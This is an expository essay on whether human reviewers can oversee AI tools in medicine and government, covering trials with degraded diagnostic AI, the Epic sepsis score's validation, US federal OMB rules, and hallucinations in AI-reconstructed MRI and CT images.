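*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial that Schlicker and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability was lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six of them (12.5%) remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

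In the first block, a physician who accepted every AI answer would have scored 90%, so the physicians lost about nine points by disagreeing. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians had to override the AI to classify a case correctly. That makes their accuracy better than it first appears, but they still got about four in ten cases wrong, and most of them kept consulting the system. A physician who recognises that the system has failed can report it once and have it withdrawn, instead of having to catch each wrong answer.

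Neely acknowledges that the trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the physicians had not finished their training, and that real systems usually fail less suddenly. The last point makes the result more worrying, if anything, since a sudden collapse should be easier to notice than a slow one. Fatigue may also explain part of the fall in accuracy, because the reliability only ever went down and so the least reliable advice came when the physicians were most tired.

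### Why the screeners did better

The difference most likely comes from the evidence each group had. A screener could check the score against a phone call and a set of records, some of which the tool had never used or had read incorrectly. The physicians had only a recording and some visual cues, which conflicted in the last block. In a clinic they could have examined the patient or ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart. The faults also differed, with most of the Allegheny scores close to correct and the heart-sound AI wrong every time by the end.

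The two designs support different conclusions. The Allegheny study observed trained staff deciding about real families, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that people would behave the same way with invented calls. But nobody assigned the errors at random, and the county learned the outcome only for families it investigated. If a screener turned down a call about a neglected child, that child may not appear in the data. In the heart-sound trial, the researchers knew the right answer to every recording and controlled when the AI failed, so they could measure both kinds of error. But they could not reproduce a working day, with a patient in the room and someone answerable for the diagnosis.

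Other trials had results closer to the heart-sound result. In the simulated mammogram test in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 images. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

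In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a larger trial in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions made the clinicians 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were unaided (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines*). Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

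Reviewers can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen. Bihorac also describes a 2026 trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. The researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions for half of the physicians. In one case, the patient's drooping eyelids and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease of the link between nerve and muscle. The AI proposed ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited a test result the physicians had not been given. The physicians exposed to errors averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it was about 23 points on each, as large as the drop in the heart-sound trial. Everyone took the course, so the trial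 did not measure how much it helped.

Reviewers did not reliably recognise a failing system in either main study. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not. Reviewers who override faulty scores well can hide the fault from managers, because results look normal unless somebody counts the overrides. A routine comparison of the tool's inputs with the original records would have exposed the zeros without the screeners' help, but this kind of system-level oversight was missing.

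### Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for keeping reviewers independent is to have them commit to a view before they see the AI's answer, on the theory that someone who has already weighed the evidence is harder to sway. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Bihorac cites, Brode recommends it to physicians and asks developers to design software that gives them the chance to do it.

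Recent results from having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's are disappointing. Neely reports that this did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial, and that in the final block the group that classified first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because the trial split only 48 physicians between the two orders, a gap in one block is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it is better evidence that the method does not solve the problem. A Stanford and Microsoft trial with 70 physicians and written cases found a similar pattern, with average reasoning scores of 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments on the method as mixed.

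One reason for these results may be that the method adds no evidence. A physician who is unsure whether a recording contains a murmur is still unsure after writing down a guess, and then sees a confident answer from the AI. The screeners, by contrast, could go back to the records when they disagreed with the tool.

In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the AI could see what the physician had written. When the physician went first, the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges that the researchers examined. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped that completely in only 3%. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own diagnoses repeated back to them. Anyone who uses the method should therefore hide the first judgment from the AI.

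Recorded first judgments may be more useful to the hospital than to the physician. They show how often physicians and the AI disagree, and a sudden rise in disagreement is a warning even if no single physician has noticed anything. Bihorac proposes that hospitals ask for a similar test before buying a diagnostic tool, in which the physician and the AI separately record their impressions of the same case, to see what happens when they differ.

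### Green's case for proof beforehand

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green objects that most research indicates people cannot perform the oversight these policies rely on. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

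Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any decision.

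Green would presume that an agency's oversight of an algorithm does not work until the agency shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why the decision suits one at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would run these experiments first with laypeople in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could refuse approval.

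The medical trials support the first objection, but Allegheny County does not fit it well. Green concedes that the county's staff overrode many errors, but cites a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. The county's screeners also kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it, whereas Green cites American judges who widened one by overriding risk scores more harshly for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that, for the same number of investigations, the tool alone would have selected 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The screeners selected 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points, which was no smaller than before the tool was introduced.

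So oversight that fails in one workplace can succeed in another. This supports Green's demand for evidence from each setting more than it supports a general presumption of failure. But a laboratory test can make oversight look better or worse than it is. If staff take invented calls less seriously than real ones, an experiment could have made the arrangement in Allegheny look like a failure even though it worked. Waiting for evidence can also delay benefits. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigated calls that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, though the tool may not be the only reason.

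It is harder to test whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems, because the answer depends on what officials would have done without the rules. Reliance on such rules is widespread. The United States Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The AI Act addresses part of the objection by requiring tests of the system itself, but it does not require the experiment Green wants.

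Neely suggests a test that needs fewer resources, in which an organisation plants errors and can repeat the exercise while the system is in use. Such a test would have revealed the weakness in the heart-sound trial within a block or two. In a hospital or a welfare office, somebody must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. Neely also suggests that the organisation set the point at which a decision passes from the machine to a person.

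### Whether a reviewer helps once the system is better

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, start from people's tendency to become complacent when working with a reliable machine. Except in special circumstances, they would keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Once a tool is that good, a complacent reviewer does little harm, but an active one also adds little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a stronger claim from critics in medicine, who hold that a reviewer of a consistently better AI introduces "noise rather than signal".

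A short calculation shows when they are right. Let *a* be the share of outputs that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The two together are then right in this share of cases:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer improves on the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its reviewer corrects 60% of its errors. Those corrections add three correct cases per hundred, but wrongly changing just over 3% of the correct outputs would cancel that gain. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still corrects 60% of its errors, wrongly changing about 0.6% is enough to cancel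 the gain. To finish at 81% in the first block of the heart-sound trial, the physicians must have changed at least 10% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best summary of the wider evidence, is consistent with this. It combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Adding AI improved results where people were the better of the two, but the combination did worse than AI alone where the AI was better. An employer who compares staff using AI only with the staff's earlier work will therefore often see an improvement, and may not learn that the AI would have done better alone. The analysis could not have included the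 Allegheny study, because the county never let the tool decide by itself.

Reviewers can help when a system stops being reliable. The heart-sound AI got every case in the last block wrong, and the physicians corrected 58% of them. But they lowered accuracy by nine points while the AI was working. If every error does equal harm, keeping them reduces total harm only if the AI fails completely more than about 13% of the time, and any hospital would want to discover such a failure much sooner than that.

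A better reply is that the tool and the screener do different tasks. The Allegheny tool predicts removals and repeat calls, while the screener decides whether an investigation is appropriate, which also depends on what the caller said, how recently the county last investigated, and how many investigators are free. A tool can be better than people at the prediction without being better at the decision. The county could not easily find out whether the tool is better at the decision, because it never learns what an investigation would have found in the families it turned away. Zerilli and colleagues' condition is therefore not met, and their argument gives no reason to remove the screener. They themselves think the most promising arrangement is for the algorithm to do the parts of the work at which it excels and for people to do the rest.

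Green accepts part of their argument. He would let an algorithm make most decisions when they need little discretion and tests show the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The legal scholar Nicholson Price goes further for medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his proposal to test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight and have experts audit random samples once it is on the market.

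For heart sounds, such an audit could compare a sample of the AI's classifications with ultrasound scans. In 20 recordings, it would find about 2 errors if the AI was 90% reliable and about 10 if reliability had fallen to 50%. An auditor could see this difference without listening to the recordings.

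## AI inside purchased software: a hospital's sepsis score and the United States federal rules

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool deliberately, and its screeners knew when they were looking at a score. Organisations often acquire AI with less thought, when a vendor adds a model to a record system or email program they bought years ago. Nobody at the organisation compared that model with the alternatives, and the vendor may keep its workings confidential. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) warns that small changes in constantly updated software can have unexpected effects, and finds no agreement in industry or government on how to test systems with embedded AI. A hospital that tested its record software before buying it may be running a different version a year later.

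### A sepsis score in the patient record

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Doctors need to recognise it early, when the signs are often unclear. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk, as part of that software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers running hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

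The first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of prediction model. It multiplied items from the patient's record by fixed weights, added them up and converted the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is an item such as whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and each *b* is a weight. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The software recalculated the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert, but the weights were the same everywhere.

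At the hospital Aquino describes, a score of 6 or more in the emergency department, or 8 or more on a ward, opened a pop-up warning that the patient might develop sepsis. If the symptoms fitted sepsis, the clinician had to open a set of treatment orders. Otherwise, the clinician could answer that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way. Clinicians could therefore dismiss an alert after examining the patient, but they had nothing to review when the score stayed low.

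### The validation at Michigan Medicine

External validation means testing a model on patients other than those its developer used, preferably at the hospital where it will be used. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from national surveillance criteria and from diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because an alert would then come too late to be useful.

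Researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the Epic score ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documentation.

At an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the published figures give these counts:

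| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while alerting for 18% of all hospitalisations. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged an average of 22 new patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. Another five patients a day developed sepsis without an alert.

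Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of the true alerts. In 660 of the 843 cases the patient received antibiotics in good time, leaving 183 in which an alert might have changed the treatment. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of these cases. If each assessment took ten minutes, a modest figure assumed here for illustration, that would be more than six hours of work per case.

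These sums assume that staff assess each patient only once. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports, from the same paper, that clinicians would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case if they reassessed patients at every alert and looked for sepsis that would begin within four hours. For a single alert per patient, it gives a figure of 15, while the university's release gives eight.

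### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. The company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also counted the 183 patients as a success because clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

A study described by EHRIntelligence found that raising the alert threshold reduced false alarms but made the model miss too many patients and detect sepsis later. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on where the hospital sets the alert.

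Differences in definition explain more. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, especially if its inputs include antibiotic orders. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that supports this explanation. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected it. The physicians in the Stanford and Microsoft trial had a similar problem when the AI repeated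 their own diagnoses.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that administrators could see the full formula on their own systems and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the model is proprietary, but a hospital cannot learn from the formula how many of its own patients the model will miss. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The Michigan study cannot refute this because it measured accuracy, not deaths, but an association does not establish that the alerts saved anyone.

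### What staff could notice and what a local test could measure

A nurse can identify a false alarm by answering an alert and finding a healthy patient, but a low score prompts no such check. A doctor who recognised sepsis unaided could look up that patient's score, but would have to do so for dozens of patients to discover that the model was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could therefore judge each alert competently without being able to see the model's overall error rate.

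Hospital staff could notice a surge in alerts, as nurses at the University of Michigan did. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery.

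The pause is a good example of system-level oversight that began with complaints from the people reviewing individual cases. But a model that alerts too rarely doesn't add to their work, so it may never prompt such complaints.

A local test would have found the missed cases quickly. Michigan Medicine could have run the model with its alerts switched off and compared the scores with later diagnoses. It had about eight sepsis cases a day, so collecting 100 would have taken less than two weeks. If the model flagged 33 of the 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 43%, which is precise enough to reject the model if the hospital required 60%. A hospital with one case every two days would need more than six months to collect 100.

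The test requires only the scores and the outcomes, not the formula. It also requires staff who can analyse them and agree on what counts as sepsis, which small hospitals may not have. In an editorial on the Michigan study, physicians from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to support data scientists for this work. They feared that more complex models might make local validation impossible. That seems too pessimistic for a tool that produces a single score, because a more complicated model does not make missed cases harder to count. However, the count may no longer apply after the vendor updates the model.

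Results from other hospitals cannot replace the local count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, though these hospitals may have the most use for a warning.

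### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site. The old version's range also suggests that it did not perform as poorly everywhere as it had at Michigan in 2021.

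To compare the sites, the researchers set a threshold for each one at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan was at the lower end, with roughly as many flagged patients per sepsis case as in 2021, although the model now caught a much larger share of the cases. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

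The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The model was already in use during the study, so its alerts may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. The study also did not examine whether fewer patients died. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without local validation. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025.

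### What the federal memoranda require

United States federal agencies have less freedom to skip the test. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the rules for their use of AI. In March 2024, its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced it in April 2025 but kept many of those practices. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The rules cover Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals but not hospitals like Michigan's.

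M-25-21 repeats an Act of Congress's definition of "AI system", which excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A companion memorandum on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would probably qualify for the exception, but one bought mainly for its AI would not. Hospital record software has many other purposes, but the public does not buy it, so a sepsis score inside it would probably not qualify.

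M-25-21's requirements apply to any function that relies on AI, not to the whole information system around it. The strictest apply where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that they apply to AI whose output is a principal basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risk or treating them. As under the European Union's rule on human oversight, having a person in charge of the decision does not change the classification. An agency can still argue that an alert only prompts a doctor to look at the patient and is not a principal basis for any decision, but an official must put that argument in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer.

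Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. If the vendor withholds the code, model and data, the agency must test it another way, such as by querying the AI and observing its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The first method resembles what the Michigan researchers did and needs little cooperation from the vendor. The second depends on the vendor's honesty, and the vendor might later train the model on the test data. OMB encourages agencies to check for that. OMB lets each agency set its own pass mark, so a weak model can meet the testing requirement if the agency sets a low one or none.

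The agency must also assess the AI's likely effects, have that assessment reviewed by someone who was not involved in developing the AI, and monitor the AI for changes after deployment. Monitoring should catch a harmful update if the agency measures performance often enough or the vendor announces the change.

M-25-21 requires agencies to provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. According to a footnote, a person cannot practicably approve the activation of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately, but the agency must still decide what other oversight and accountability would be appropriate. For the maker of an automatic lift brake, for example, this is clearer than Article 14. OMB also includes risks from AI that works in the background or "silently declines to take an action", as a sepsis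 model does when it fails to alert.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can also exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible.

### Inventories and compliance in 2026

Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) says it would be "impracticable" to list every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products. Agencies may therefore report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting email, drafting documents and unlocking phones with facial recognition. They must list other embedded AI individually, and high-impact AI in every case. But they can list only the AI they know about, so a buyer needs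 a contract that requires the vendor to disclose new AI features.

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies and reported uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published an update.

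Some agencies reduced their obligations by classifying AI systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two high-impact entries this way, including Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which exempted them from the practices. This may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts documents is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, reported no high-impact AI at all. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed in September. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of the inventory. Managers said the model was not high-impact, even though it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better case, because OMB presumes that AI used to detect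 fraudulent use of government services is high-impact, and its guidance requires agencies to include pilots in their inventories.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already criticised the same agency in May. GAO found that the agency had published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not determine why earlier inventories were missing, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. The public may learn little even from a complete inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses at the Internal Revenue Service, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development.

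In February, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. On OMB's form, agencies report whether they tested a high-impact system before deploying it, but not the result. A federal hospital could truthfully report that it had tested a sepsis score that missed two-thirds of cases.

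## AI that builds the medical image before anyone sees it

In many modern MRI and CT scanners, a neural network helps produce the image, which is the radiologist's main evidence. The radiologist still decides whether the image shows a tumour, and so oversees the diagnosis, but cannot see what the network added or removed. By contrast, doctors could check Epic's sepsis score against the rest of the patient's record.

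### How a network fills in a scan

An MRI scanner uses magnetic fields and radio pulses to make hydrogen in the body give off a faint signal. Each measurement of this signal records how strongly one pattern of light and dark stripes contributes to the picture. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and narrow ones carry edges and fine detail. Researchers call the set of measurements k-space. A computer builds the picture by adding up the stripes at their measured strengths.

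The MRI scanner collects k-space line by line, at a rate set by the hardware. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that the main way to shorten a scan is therefore to collect fewer lines. If 256 lines take four minutes, collecting every fourth line takes one minute, a fourfold acceleration. In CT, which uses X-rays, the main reason to collect less or noisier data is to reduce the patient's radiation dose.

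When lines are missing, many pictures fit the data. In a picture of two pixels, k-space is two numbers: the sum of the pixels' brightnesses and the difference between them. Suppose the scanner measures only the sum and gets 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 8 and 2. A program trained on healthy tissue, where neighbouring pixels are usually alike, will output 5 and 5. If a small lesion had made one pixel brighter, the picture won't show it, even though the picture matches the measurement exactly.

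The same is true of full-sized images. Let *x* be the true image, *y* the measurements, and *A* a matrix that describes which measurements the scanner takes, with fewer rows than the image has pixels:

y = Ax

There are then patterns *r* for which Ar = 0, so that

A(x + r) = Ax = y

The image fits the scanner's measurements equally well with or without *r*, so comparing it with those measurements cannot show whether *r* belongs there.

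Older methods choose among the possible pictures by general rules. Compressed sensing, for example, looks for the picture with the simplest mathematical description. A network learns its rules from examples. Developers delete some of the lines from complete scans, make rough images from the rest, and adjust the network until it turns them into something close to the complete images. Many networks also repeatedly restore the measured values as they work. This keeps the image consistent with the data, but as the two pixels show, the data leave much of the picture undetermined.

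### What the radiologist can check

The radiologist receives a finished image. Seeing the k-space data would not help, because nobody can read anatomy from it. Medical professionals can often recognise older kinds of error, such as the streaks around a metal implant, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But invented anatomy, which researchers call a hallucination, looks real. In one of the paper's examples, a network turned a single loop of bowel into two, and the error became clear only in comparison with the full-resolution scan. A patient who has a fast scan normally has no complete scan for comparison.

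Radiologists have some independent evidence, including symptoms, earlier scans and other images from the same session. They can also order a conventional repeat, but only if something makes them suspicious, and a lesion that the network has removed won't, just as a low sepsis score gave doctors no reason for suspicion. Recording a first judgment before seeing the AI's answer doesn't help either, because the radiologist sees nothing until the network has built the image.

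Some images pass through two networks. In July, the FDA (2026) cleared the latest version of SwiftMR, a program that removes noise from MRI images and sharpens them. It runs automatically in the background and accepts images that the scanner's own network has already reconstructed. AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools* reports that, by the company's count, more than 1,700 hospitals and imaging centres use it. In the company's example, it cut a brain scan from 15 minutes to 9 on a scanner that was already using a network.

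### Invented and lost detail

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six well-performing networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They began by searching for tiny changes to an image that would do the most damage. If *f* is the network and *r* the change, their program looked for an *r* that made this quantity as large as possible:

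½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term measures how much the reconstructed image changes. The second penalises large values of *r*, and λ sets how heavily. In a network trained on heart scans, a change invisible to the eye produced false features that would be hard to dismiss as errors. In another network, a small heart symbol the researchers had drawn on a brain scan gradually vanished. The same changes had no effect on conventional methods.

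They also added playing-card symbols and lettering to scans as stand-ins for small lesions. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them, and one of the MRI networks blurred them badly. The heart-scan network reproduced them clearly, although its training images contained nothing like them. Three networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they had trained on. An operator who slows down a scan to take more measurements could therefore get a less accurate image.

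Ordinary noise may rarely resemble changes that a program has chosen to cause errors. Antun and colleagues said that only large statistical tests of each network could establish how often such errors occur. Newer designs have the same weakness. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes how invisible changes inserted false structures into the output of state-of-the-art MRI networks, although this attack was also deliberate.

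Some networks in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition run by Facebook's AI researchers and New York University's medical school, produced false anatomy without any attack. Muckley and colleagues gave the teams 6,405 brain scans for training and validation, and tested their networks on 894 others with lines of raw data deleted. Six radiologists ranked the three best entries in each category on six cases, using the complete scans as a reference.

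At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists often saw little difference in how well the finalists showed disease. Several said that none of the eightfold images would be acceptable, and neither would fourfold images from makes of scanner absent from the training data. One entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly caused by surgical staples. Another had a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. Some networks turned an abnormality into a normal structure, such as a fold of the brain, which is especially dangerous because a radiologist would have no reason to question it.

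These images still scored high on structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure on which 1 means that two images are identical. SSIM covers the whole image, so a false vessel, which takes up very little of it, barely lowers the score. SSIM was better at ranking whole methods than at revealing such errors. In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best rating.

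Kc and colleagues have developed a way to find local errors. Their program slides a small window across the network's image and a complete scan of the same patient. In each window it measures how well the two agree on stripes of a given width *q*:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the stripes in the two windows, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers stripes of that width in every direction. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The program flags a window if agreement falls below a set level while the stripes are still fairly broad.

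The researchers tested this on a network that sharpens low-resolution CT images, using 12,032 windows from one patient. The program flagged 3.7% of windows with the smooth image setting used in training and 6.5% with a sharper one. In one place the network had turned fat into air, which could mislead a radiologist because even a little air in the wrong place can be a sign of disease. A more advanced network scored better on SSIM but had more windows flagged, though some of these may have been false alarms. The method can help a manufacturer before sale, but a hospital can't use it on an ordinary fast scan because it requires a complete scan for comparison.

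Other researchers are working on warnings that work without a complete scan. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) accepts that some hallucinations may be unavoidable, and suggests giving radiologists a map of the uncertain areas alongside the image. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) proposes algorithms for assessing whether a network's reconstructions can be trusted, and tests them on MRI. A reliable map would restore some of the epistemic access that radiologists have lost.

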